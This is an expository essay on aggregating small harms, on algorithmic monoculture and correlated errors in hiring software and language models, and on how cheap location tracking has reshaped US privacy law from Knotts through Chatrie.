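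But heaps exist, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, even if philosophers disagree about where. Parfit used an example about thirst to show how badly it goes wrong. A thousand wounded men lie in a desert, and 1,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Once 100 people have poured, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and each extra pint adds a thousandth of a pint to his share, which he can't notice. If an unnoticeable amount could never relieve thirst, a man who drank a full pint would be no better off than one who drank a tenth of a pint.

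We can also avoid the paradox by giving up the idea that a practice must be either fine or wrong. Each extra file may make the office's conduct slightly harder to defend, and we don't need an exact boundary to see that 20,000 unchecked files a day are worse than 20. Officials who need a boundary can choose one. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is somewhat arbitrary, but a town is better off with it than with no limit. The earlier audit example gave an exact answer, 500 files a day, only because it assumed exact costs.

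John Taurek's objection is more fundamental. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argued that each death is a terrible loss to the person who dies, but nobody suffers the sum of five deaths, just as mild headaches in many people don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Similarly, no claimant suffers 400 wrongful refusals.

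The objection doesn't apply to the bandits or the torturers, because each victim bears the combined effect of the missing beans or the turns of the switch. It does apply to Maner's bank customers, and it makes the $6,000 total look less important. It also applies to the 400 refusals, but there it seems weak. Few people would toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million. Philosophers such as Frances Kamm have offered a reply that doesn't depend on anyone suffering the combined loss. They point out that if one life against one life is a tie, and a second person joins one side, tossing a coin treats that person's life as if it made no difference.

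Some philosophers take a middle position, on which we may add up harms only when they are serious enough to compare with the harm on the other side. On this view, 400 lost benefit claims would weigh more than one, but no number of six-cent losses could outweigh a death. It is hard to define "serious enough". *On the Concept of a Morally Relevant Harm* points out that if we sort harms into bands, we may have to compare two harms from opposite ends of one band, yet refuse to compare two that are closer together in severity because a boundary falls between them.

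### Benefits add up too

Anyone who adds up a program's errors should also add up its benefits. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. If six in every 1,000 women have a cancer to find, the difference is about one extra detection for every 2,500 women screened. That is a very small chance for any one woman, but it adds up to about 400 more cancers detected if a million women are screened.

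The value of those detections depends on whether finding the cancers earlier helps the women who have them. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, which would be a good sign, but the difference could be due to chance. In any case, someone who thinks tiny chances never matter would have to ignore this benefit along with the program's one-in-a-million deaths.

Totals also leave out who gains and who loses. If a benefits program wrongly refuses 400 people and pays thousands of others a week early, the total benefit of the early payments may outweigh the harm of the refusals, but the 400 are still owed their money. Taurek's objection to adding up different people's losses has some force here, even for people who reject his willingness to toss a coin between saving one person and saving five.

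The arithmetic is the same when people do the work. After 50 days, 1,000 clerks would also have a 63% chance of having caused a death. If a third radiologist found the same extra cancers as the AI, the women would benefit just as much. The bandits and torturers are people, and Kagan notes that a fishing village can ruin its lake without complicated technology. Parfit thought conditions had changed by 1984, because each person could slightly affect thousands or millions of others, but his examples were things like car exhausts.

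It matters whether the acts belong to one agent or to many. A thousand clerks in separate towns could each call two wrongful refusals a week an ordinary failing. The operator of the program could not say the same of about 400 a day, and neither could a ministry that employed all 1,000 clerks.

Maner's theft looks like an exception only because it is profitable for a programmer and wouldn't be for people working by hand. A thousand crooked tellers with 100 accounts each could steal the same $6,000 a year, or $6 per teller, and each customer would still lose six cents a year. But at $200 for an eight-hour day, a teller's time is worth about 0.7 cents a second, so a transfer that took even one second would cost more than the half-cent it brought in.

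## When one decision rule replaces many separate deciders

An applicant rejected for one job can usually apply for another, and the rejection is easier to accept when the next employer may judge differently. Employers are less likely to judge differently when they buy the same screening software. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if all the farmers plant the same crop.

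A monoculture can develop without any increase in the speed or number of decisions. If ten employers all adopt one rule, they will reject the same people, even if each employer judges and rejects the same number of applications as before.

### From one arbitrary rejection to many

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary hiring rule wrongs nobody when a single employer uses it, but becomes a moral problem when a whole sector does. They imagine a manager who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. The other candidates would call this arbitrary. If they mean that she follows no rule, they are mistaken, because she does follow one, as does any algorithm. If she has a duty to serve the public or the candidates, she has failed in that duty, and calling her rule arbitrary adds nothing to the complaint. The candidates could also mean that the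 rule serves her own aims badly, because shoelaces don't predict who will work well. But that complaint assumes she owes it to them to pursue her own interests more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think that anyone has such a duty.

So on their view an isolated arbitrary rejection wrongs no one unless another right is at stake. An employer who advertised certain qualifications may have promised to judge applicants by them. A criminal defendant has a right to an accurate decision. An employer who rejects someone because of her race wrongs her, but not because the decision is arbitrary, since using race as a proxy for other traits is wrong even when it is profitable. A benefits office also differs from the manager with the shoelaces, because the law entitles people who meet the conditions to the money.

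Machine learning makes arbitrary rules likely, because a model can pick up accidental patterns in the examples it learns from. One system that appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognize scans from ambulances, whose portable scanners stamped the word PORTABLE on each image. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. If the few graduates of Williams College in an employer's records happened to do badly, a model trained on those records might reject every Williams graduate.

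A Williams graduate can apply elsewhere if one employer uses such a model, but not if most employers in the sector do. Creel and Hellman think exclusion from a whole sector is a serious harm whatever the reason for it. They don't defend this at length, but they point out that very different moral theories could support it, since the person may have too little freedom to shape her life or may end up among the worst off. The harm grows with the share of the sector the rule covers and with the importance of the opportunity, and it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even help the employers. A rule that predicts performance well has some justification, though Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough.

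Creel and Hellman want to stop one rule from deciding everything. They don't propose to find and correct every mistaken rejection, because software that could identify those applicants would not have rejected them. Instead, they suggest that employers keep a set of roughly equally good models and pick one at random for each decision, with little or no loss to the employers. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are well qualified. One model picks out nine of the ten and misses Juan. Another, equally accurate, misses Alice. If every employer buys the first model, Juan never makes a shortlist, even though the second model is just as good. If ten employers each pick between the two models at random, Juan and Alice would each make about five shortlists, and each would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of making none.

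Randomizing helps only if the models make different mistakes. If every model in the set rejects Williams graduates, it makes no difference which one the employer draws. They also propose making it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate hiring in a sector, but they acknowledge that rival companies that train their models on the same data may still reject the same people.

### What correlation does to the numbers

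If ten employers each reject half of all applicants and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same fixed rule, they reject the same people, so the chance is 50%. The average applicant gets five rejections either way, but most people get between three and seven when decisions are independent, while everyone gets either ten or none under the shared rule.

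Most real deciders fall between these extremes. Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to fall on the same cases, so that one failure makes another more likely. Let N be the number of decisions, p the chance that any one of them is an error, and r the correlation between any two errors. When r is 0, one error tells us nothing about the next, and when r is 1, either every decision is wrong or none is. The expected number of errors is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the total spreads around that number, is

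Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

Each decision contributes p(1 − p), plus r × p(1 − p) for its pairing with each of the other N − 1 decisions. If the errors are unrelated, the pairs contribute nothing and the bracket equals 1.

For the benefits program, with 20,000 files a day and a 2% error rate, Np is 400. If the errors are unrelated, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 20, and nearly every day has between 340 and 460 errors. If r is 0.01, the bracket rises to about 201 and the standard deviation to about 281. A correlation that small would hardly matter with ten files, but it matters here because it applies to every pair among 20,000.

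A correlation of 0.01 could arise if the error rate were 0.6% on half the days and 3.4% on the other half, perhaps because some days bring a batch of claims that the program handles badly. The average is still 400 errors a day, but good days have about 120 and bad days about 680. An appeals desk with enough staff for 450 hearings a day would be mostly idle on the good days and overwhelmed on the bad ones. A thousand clerks with separate habits would rarely have such days, but they would have them as often as the program if they all used the same faulty manual.

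### Four million job applications

Screening software is common enough for this to matter. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies another vendor, pymetrics, using records the company supplied. The records cover about 4.2 million applications that some 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

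Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job and, for contrast, random profiles from its database. On average, the model does not recommend 41.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count these people as rejected, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to look further at anyone without a recommendation. The researchers could not see whom the employers hired.

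Of the people who applied to four positions, 10%, or about 3,600 people, got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The 4% figure has attracted attention, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues compare them with a baseline of independence. If one woman applied to firms X, Y and Z, the baseline is the chance that all three would reject if each had instead considered a different, randomly chosen person, with its rejection rate unchanged. As a rough illustration, if four positions each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four, compared with the 10% who actually were. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, and the gap was far too large to be due to chance.

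Identical models caused little of this. Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one employer, but very few applicants were assessed by the same model at different companies. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could therefore hurt their chances at several employers for most of a year.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for everything. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, people applied to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied to. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. For these applicants, employers' use of one vendor's software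 meant a longer search, a milder harm than exclusion from a whole sector.

The records also show how a vendor's overall figures can hide unequal treatment. American regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. No racial group fell below that threshold when all positions were combined, but Black applicants fell below it at 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data to test. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the true extent is uncertain.

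### Would separate human deciders disagree more?

These results show that the software's rejections cluster on the same people. To know whether the shared software causes this, we need to know how much separate employers' rejections cluster without it. Bommasani and colleagues use an earlier study in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that data, the share of applicants rejected by every firm was about what we would expect if the firms' decisions were statistically independent.

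The invented applicants are a poor stand-in for real ones. Kline's team wanted to detect discrimination, so they varied signals such as race, gender and age and made the résumés otherwise equally appealing. They generally didn't send identical résumés to several firms, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés with the same name and demographic signals as one person, even when other details, such as the address, differed. The jobs in Kline's study were all entry-level, while the pymetrics positions went up to director. Some of the firms in Kline's study also used algorithms, so the comparison isn't purely between software and people.

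The most serious problem is the assumption that all applicants are equally appealing, because it leaves out a reason why independent deciders would reject the same people. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and each manager rejects 20% of strong applicants and 80% of weak ones. The overall rejection rate is still 50%. Ten managers who never communicate would all reject a weak applicant 10.7% of the time (0.8^10). About 5.4% of all applicants would then fail everywhere, more than fifty times the 0.1% from the simple calculation. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the applicants were. Without one, their baseline can't separate shared mistakes from cases where managers correctly agree that someone is a poor fit.

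*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, does compare people and machines on the same cases. It used 656 photographs of skin lesions that two dermatologists and two models had each classified as malignant or benign. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. But it varied significantly with skin tone only for the models. They both failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. Two dermatologists are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that different people's mistakes are independent.

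Toups and colleagues also tested commercial systems that recognize speech, facial expressions and the tone of written reviews. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' systems had error rates of about 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed on 12.9%. Competition did little to help the speakers whom no system understood. When one company's system improved, on average only about 10% of the errors it corrected were ones both rivals also made, even though such errors made up 27% of those it could have corrected.

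Part of the clustering occurs because some cases are harder than others. On lesions that both dermatologists had classified correctly, the two models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. But Toups and colleagues also found that all three commercial systems got some pictures of faces wrong that people label easily.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined how often language models, the programs behind chatbots, agree on multiple-choice questions. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so the result depended on which models they included. When they included only OpenAI's models, questions that all of them got wrong just looked hard,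 and the models looked independent. When they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the correlation reappeared.

The same uncertainty affects the hiring data. An applicant who would be bad at the job looks the same in pymetrics's records as a good applicant whom every pymetrics model underrates. To tell them apart, someone would have to hire a sample of rejected applicants and see how they performed.

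### Language models as recruiters

Employers who buy from different companies may get less variety than they expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to one set of four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when different companies had made the models. Jo and colleagues later re-examined these data, among others, so unequal question difficulty may explain much of the agreement.

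Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real résumés, in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. However, all the firms in each market advertised the same job, and some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuited to it.

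*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines where the agreement comes from. It tested ten openly available language models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version trained further, for example to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented candidates to call back for an interview, across 76 occupations. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called that candidate back less than half the time. By this measure, the base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained models 17.3%. If each model had favored one of the two at random, the figure would have been about 1%.

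Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified, not from race, gender or age. After post-training, their choices depended more on the candidates' skills, degrees and past jobs. Each choice was between two people, so an "excluded" candidate had lost to the same rival at least nine times, which an employer would want if the rival was better. The effect of age is harder to defend, because the older and younger versions of a candidate had the same qualifications. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial ones may differ.

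### When the number of jobs is fixed

Rejection matters mostly because it can leave someone without a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a monoculture doesn't leave more people without one. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the ten employers described above, which each approve half of them but have only 500 vacancies between them. With independent decisions, 999 people get at least one approval and compete for the 500 jobs. With one shared rule, 500 people get ten approvals each and 500 get none. In both cases, the employers fill 500 vacancies and 500 people end up without a job.

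Hedden and Raghavan think critics overlook this because they assume that every applicant above some fixed score gets hired. Under that assumption, there are more jobs when employers use different rules. If the number of jobs is fixed, rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, even if the firms share a ranking, because the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next.

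The smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. The first firm hires its top choice, and the second hires whichever of the other two it ranks higher. Every ranking is equally likely.

| How the firms rank candidates | Possible cases | Cases in which C gets no job | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared ranking | 6 | 2 | one third |
| Separate rankings | 36 | 12 | one third |

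With a shared ranking, C goes without a job only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. With separate rankings, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. The first firm hires A under two of its six rankings, and the second then chooses B over C under three of its six, so C loses in six combinations. C also loses in the six combinations where the first firm hires B and the second prefers A to C, for a total of 12 out of 36. Because A and B face the same odds as C, each candidate is jobless in one third of cases under either system.

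Critics might object that a monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group, because one algorithm can easily be biased against a group while 90 algorithms are unlikely to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last. If every firm ranks you second and each has a different favorite, you get no job. Which system is riskier for a group depends on what we assume about the available algorithms. If every one of them puts some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is sure to exclude a group, while separate ones may not. If none has such an extreme bias, a shared algorithm can't exclude an entire group, but an unlucky combination of separate ones still could. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct in one ranking than in the combined results of many.

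Another answer is that people deserve a chance, even if the number of jobs is the same. In an unpublished manuscript, Creel argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human recruiter looks at their application, and that employers could give more people this chance at little cost. Hedden and Raghavan compare this with a sports league, where a team that misses the playoffs had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can bring practice or encouragement, but think an extra look at a résumé is worth little to someone who never hears about it and doesn't get the job. They also doubt that fairness requires something like a lottery when some applicants are better qualified.

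The same people might still go without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance. They add that separate rules don't guarantee turnover either. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still out of work.

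This reply is less convincing for traits that people can't change, such as the college they attended. But even if neither firm ever changes its ranking, separate rankings help only slightly in the example with three candidates. If only the order in which the firms hire varies, C is jobless every year in 10 of the 36 possible combinations of rankings (28%), compared with 33% under a fixed shared ranking. Larger markets may behave differently.

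These replies considerably weaken Creel and Hellman's argument about hiring. Creel and Hellman hold that nobody has a general right to a non-arbitrary rejection and that the moral problem is exclusion from many opportunities. But if just as many people go without a job when employers use separate rules, a shared rule can't be faulted for excluding more people. Creel and Hellman can still object that a shared arbitrary rule excludes people for no good reason, but separate arbitrary rules do that too.

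### What employers lose by sharing a ranking

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture wastes information. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers can all do worse by switching to the same, more accurate algorithm. In an invented example, two firms choose in random order among three candidates, one of whom is clearly the best. Each firm's own method ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A shared algorithm is more accurate, with 70%, 17% and 13%.

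If both firms use their own methods, they miss the best candidate only when the first to choose fails to rank that person first (40%) and the second ranks that person below the other remaining candidate (30%), which happens 12% of the time. If both use the shared algorithm, the second firm no longer makes a separate assessment, so they miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 13% of the time. Yet each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. When both use their own methods, each has a 44% chance of hiring the best candidate. A firm that switches alone raises its chance to about 51% and lowers the other's to about 41%, so the other switches too. Each then has a 43.5% chance, slightly below the original 44%.

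Hedden and Raghavan also worry about exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile on a hiring platform, the software may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it. With several separate platforms, the same person has several chances to be noticed. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model where people always choose the option that looks best so far, a society that pools its information is more likely to overlook the best option in the long run than one with separate groups. In their hiring simulations, firms with separate information also did better than firms that shared a single source of equal quality.

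Hedden and Raghavan don't regard either objection as decisive. Human recruiters also make correlated errors, for example by overrating attractive candidates, so their decisions vary less than the models assume. A firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks, and large platforms already experiment on purpose. One algorithm could also combine many people's judgments. In the simulations, firms using a shared ranking that averaged all their estimates hired better people than firms deciding separately. They admit that this may be impractical, because an employer who had to collect many hiring managers' opinions would have little reason to buy the software.

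The effects on applicants are mixed. When firms share a ranking, the people at the top get offers from everyone and can choose the firm they like best, as Kim and colleagues found in simulations. They also found that sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used one model. This helps people who can't apply widely and hurts those who hoped to succeed by persistence.

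### Where places are not limited

The defense of monoculture assumes that when one person is rejected, someone else gets the place. Hedden and Raghavan think this is roughly true of loans and college places as well as jobs, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. But it is plainly false of many other decisions. If two doctors miss a cancer because they rely on the same model, no other patient gets a diagnosis in exchange, and the second opinion was worthless. Likewise, when no voice system understands a speaker, no one else is understood in their place.

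Sharing a rule can also leave more people with nothing when benefits go to everyone who qualifies. Suppose 20,000 qualifying families each apply to three hardship schemes that have enough money for all of them, and each scheme wrongly refuses 2%. If the errors are independent, the chance that a family gets nothing is 0.02^3, or eight in a million, so probably no family does. If all three schemes use the same rule, 400 families get nothing. Real schemes with separate rules would fall in between, because confusing paperwork might lead all three to wrongly refuse the same family.

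## When watching people and combining records becomes cheap

A shared rule does harm when many decisions fall on the same person, and observations can also pile up on one person before anyone makes a decision about them. A police officer who writes down the number plate of a passing car does nothing wrong, since anyone on the pavement can read it. Cameras can now record nearly every plate that passes. According to an article in the online magazine The Flaw, the American company Flock Safety scans 20 billion vehicles a month and feeds the results into a searchable nationwide database.

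An officer who wrote down a license plate every ten seconds during 21 eight-hour shifts would record about 60,000 plates a month. Matching Flock's cameras would take some 330,000 officers, plus people to sort through their notes. No police force would pay for that, so lawmakers didn't have to decide whether to allow recording on this scale until cameras made it cheap.

One sighting of a car places it on one street, but a few hundred combined can show police where the driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Combining sightings reveals this even when collecting them is expensive. A team of detectives who followed one driver for a month would learn the same things, but low cost lets police learn them about everyone.

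### Limits that nobody wrote down

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that much of our privacy never depended on law. Some barriers are built deliberately, such as a fence that a landowner puts up to keep people out. Others are side effects of the technology of the day, and Surden calls these "latent structural constraints". For example, we expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because people across the street can't see inside.

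Court records are public, and some contain social security numbers or bank details. When they existed only on paper, a snoop had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone bothered, so nobody needed a law against snooping. Once courts put searchable files online, the protection that this effort had provided disappeared, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

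Surden compares this to repealing a law. If lawmakers had repealed a statute protecting those bank details, everyone would know that people had lost a right. When technology has the same effect, officials may assume that earlier lawmakers chose to leave the information unprotected, when those lawmakers had never needed to consider it. Effort also limits many other activities, including how many papers and job applications people submit, but people may not know that their privacy depends on it.

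Lawmakers need not replace every barrier that disappears. The difficulty of searching records kept out snoops, but it also kept out researchers who wanted to compare sentences across thousands of court cases. Surden wants lawmakers to ask whether the old protection was worth having and, if it was, to forbid only the harmful uses.

The US Supreme Court had recognized a similar interest in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for one man's rap sheet, a list of his arrests, charges and convictions. Much of what such a list contains is already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the justices let the FBI withhold the list because a summary in one place threatens privacy in a way that scattered records don't. They called the privacy that comes from records being scattered "practical obscurity".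 The ruling interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, so it limits what federal agencies have to release but doesn't give anyone a general right to remain obscure.

### What it costs to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, quantified this kind of protection. They estimated that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour and worked out how many hours each way of tracking a suspect would take. They left out the price of equipment and the time agents spend studying the results.

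| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

A beeper only sends out a signal, so two agents still have to drive after it. A GPS device reports its own position, so agents only have to install and remove it. Tracking a car for 28 days costs $240 with GPS and $184,800 with five cars, or 770 times as much.

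As a rule of thumb for courts, Bankston and Soltani propose that a new surveillance method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the previous method, or less. Tracking someone with a beeper costs about 40% as much as following them with five cars, so it doesn't violate that expectation, but GPS tracking does because it costs less than a tenth as much as using a beeper. They admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they think judges could apply it easily.

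The rule gives odd results for short periods. By their figures, installing and removing either device takes $200 of agents' time. After that, the beeper costs $105 an hour, while GPS costs a flat $40 a month. A month or less of GPS tracking therefore costs $240, and the beeper reaches ten times that, $2,400, after about 21 hours. Under the rule, GPS tracking would violate the driver's privacy if it lasted a full day but not if it lasted an afternoon, and the cutoff depends on how long it takes to wire a device to a car battery. The rule also fails when costs fall gradually. If each new method cost half as much as the one before, ten of them would make tracking about 1,000 times cheaper without any single step breaking the rule.

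Cost still explains why the question has become urgent. Bankston and Soltani quote Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote in 2007 about programs that might track every car in the country. He warned courts not to assume that such a program must be lawful because it was merely "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers".

Posner's remark is the thousand-clerks comparison applied to police, and most people would surely object to the ten million officers too. East Germany came closer than most countries to employing police on that scale. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, as well as a large network of informants. At that ratio, the United States would need nearly two million staff. People object to the Stasi even though humans did the watching, so the objection to mass surveillance is at least partly about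 scale. Machines make that objection more pressing because a government no longer has to recruit and pay so many people to watch.

### From one journey to a month of journeys

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have generally held that police conduct a search when they intrude on privacy that people reasonably expect. Police usually need a warrant for a search, but if what they do doesn't count as one, this amendment doesn't stop them from doing it to anyone, without giving a reason.

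In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper in a container of chloroform and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. The Court's reasoning is close to the parity argument, since it lets police use a device to learn what they could have seen for themselves. The defendant objected that police would be free to track any citizen around the clock. The justices answered that different principles might apply if that ever became possible.

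By 2012, watching people had become much easier. In *United States v. Jones*, decided that year, police had put a GPS device on a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. A lower court had already ruled against the police using what lawyers call the mosaic theory, which holds that many observations, each permissible, can together amount to a search. The lower court reasoned that one visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby supply store reveals much more.

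The Supreme Court decided *Jones* on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed by attaching the device. But five of the nine justices thought that tracking someone for so long would violate their privacy even without a trespass. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, argued that before computers, following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, so people reasonably expected that police wouldn't do it. He thought short-term tracking was acceptable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was more concerned with what tracking reveals, and pointed out that even a short period could include a trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer.

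*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this protection to phone records. Police investigating several robberies had ordered a phone company to provide seven days of data showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, partly because phone records let police trace a person's past movements. With a beeper or a GPS device, officers must choose whom to follow before they start, but phone companies keep records on everyone, so police can choose later. The Court did not decide whether police could freely take less than a week of data.

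### Two hours of location data

The Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) involved a police request for much less than a week of data. In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. With no suspect, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its Location History records, which logged the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within 20 meters.

Google first reported 19 phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It then gave the police two hours of movements for nine of those phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the officers first asked for extra location data and account details for all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. If the police had needed to follow 19 people through the streets, they would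 have had to choose among them.

On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. The ruling could rest on the amount of data, on how cheaply the police got it, or on what it can reveal.

The ruling doesn't depend on how much the police obtained. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search, but Justice Elena Kagan rejected this in her majority opinion. She wrote that if an officer opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug, that is still a search. In *Katz*, where the Court also found a search, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of phone calls.

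The ease of surveillance matters more. Kagan stressed that police could reconstruct people's past movements at the click of a button. Alito, who dissented, thought this was all that mattered under her reasoning, and that police would now need a warrant whenever new technology made location data easy to get. But no other justice joined that part of his dissent, and Kagan gave other reasons. Location History follows people into homes and clinics, where an officer could not have tailed them, and people use it as a private journal, for example to look up a restaurant they visited two weeks earlier.

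What the data can reveal also matters, even if the police find nothing intimate, because officers can't know in advance what they will find. But this can't be the whole explanation, because under a 1976 ruling police still don't need a warrant for bank records. As Alito pointed out, those records can show which churches and political groups someone gives money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist.

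The three considerations fit together if the main concern is what police can do with the whole database. Kagan called it "a virtual panopticon", after a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate. Taking only two hours of data does little to restrain police when a complete record lets them pick the right two hours. *Chatrie* therefore counts against the idea that surveillance becomes a search only after a certain number of days. The quantity that matters in the ruling is how much data is stored about everyone, rather than how much was taken about Chatrie.

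Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search, but he wasn't satisfied with the majority's reasons. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy if an officer could tail that person for two hours without doing so. Kagan answered that the officers in *Knotts* used crude technology and stayed on public roads. Her opinion also suggests a stronger answer. An officer who begins tailing a robber after the robbery can't find out where he was beforehand. To match Google's records, the police would have needed to tail everyone in advance, which would be just as alarming as the database.

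Gorsuch's own solution makes scale irrelevant. He thinks the records were Chatrie's property, much like a diary, so looking through them would be a search even if Google had only one user.

Google received its first warrant for this kind of search in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. In Surden's terms, Google has put up a deliberate barrier in place of a latent one.

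### Counting observations or restoring a balance

The legal scholar Orin Kerr criticized the mosaic theory in 2012, soon after *Jones*. Courts normally decide whether each police action, such as opening a bag, is a search. Under the mosaic theory, a series of actions becomes a search at some point even though no single action is one. Kerr objected that nobody could tell police officers when they had reached that point.

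He also asked which observations judges should count together. Suppose six hours of tracking is the limit, and police follow a driver from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. That could count as one 12-hour period, which exceeds the limit, or as two six-hour periods, which do not. Kagan used almost the same example in *Chatrie* against the government's proposal to exempt short periods. She also asked whether the allowance would double if state and federal police were both investigating.

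As with speed limits, courts or lawmakers can simply choose how much surveillance is too much. Deciding which observations to count together is harder. If each method had its own six-day limit, police could collect six days of phone records, six of GPS data and six of plate readings. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes police centers that already combine camera feeds, plate readers and gunshot sensors. A single limit covering every method would avoid this problem, but enforcing it would require a record of every time police had watched each person, and that record would itself reveal a lot about them.

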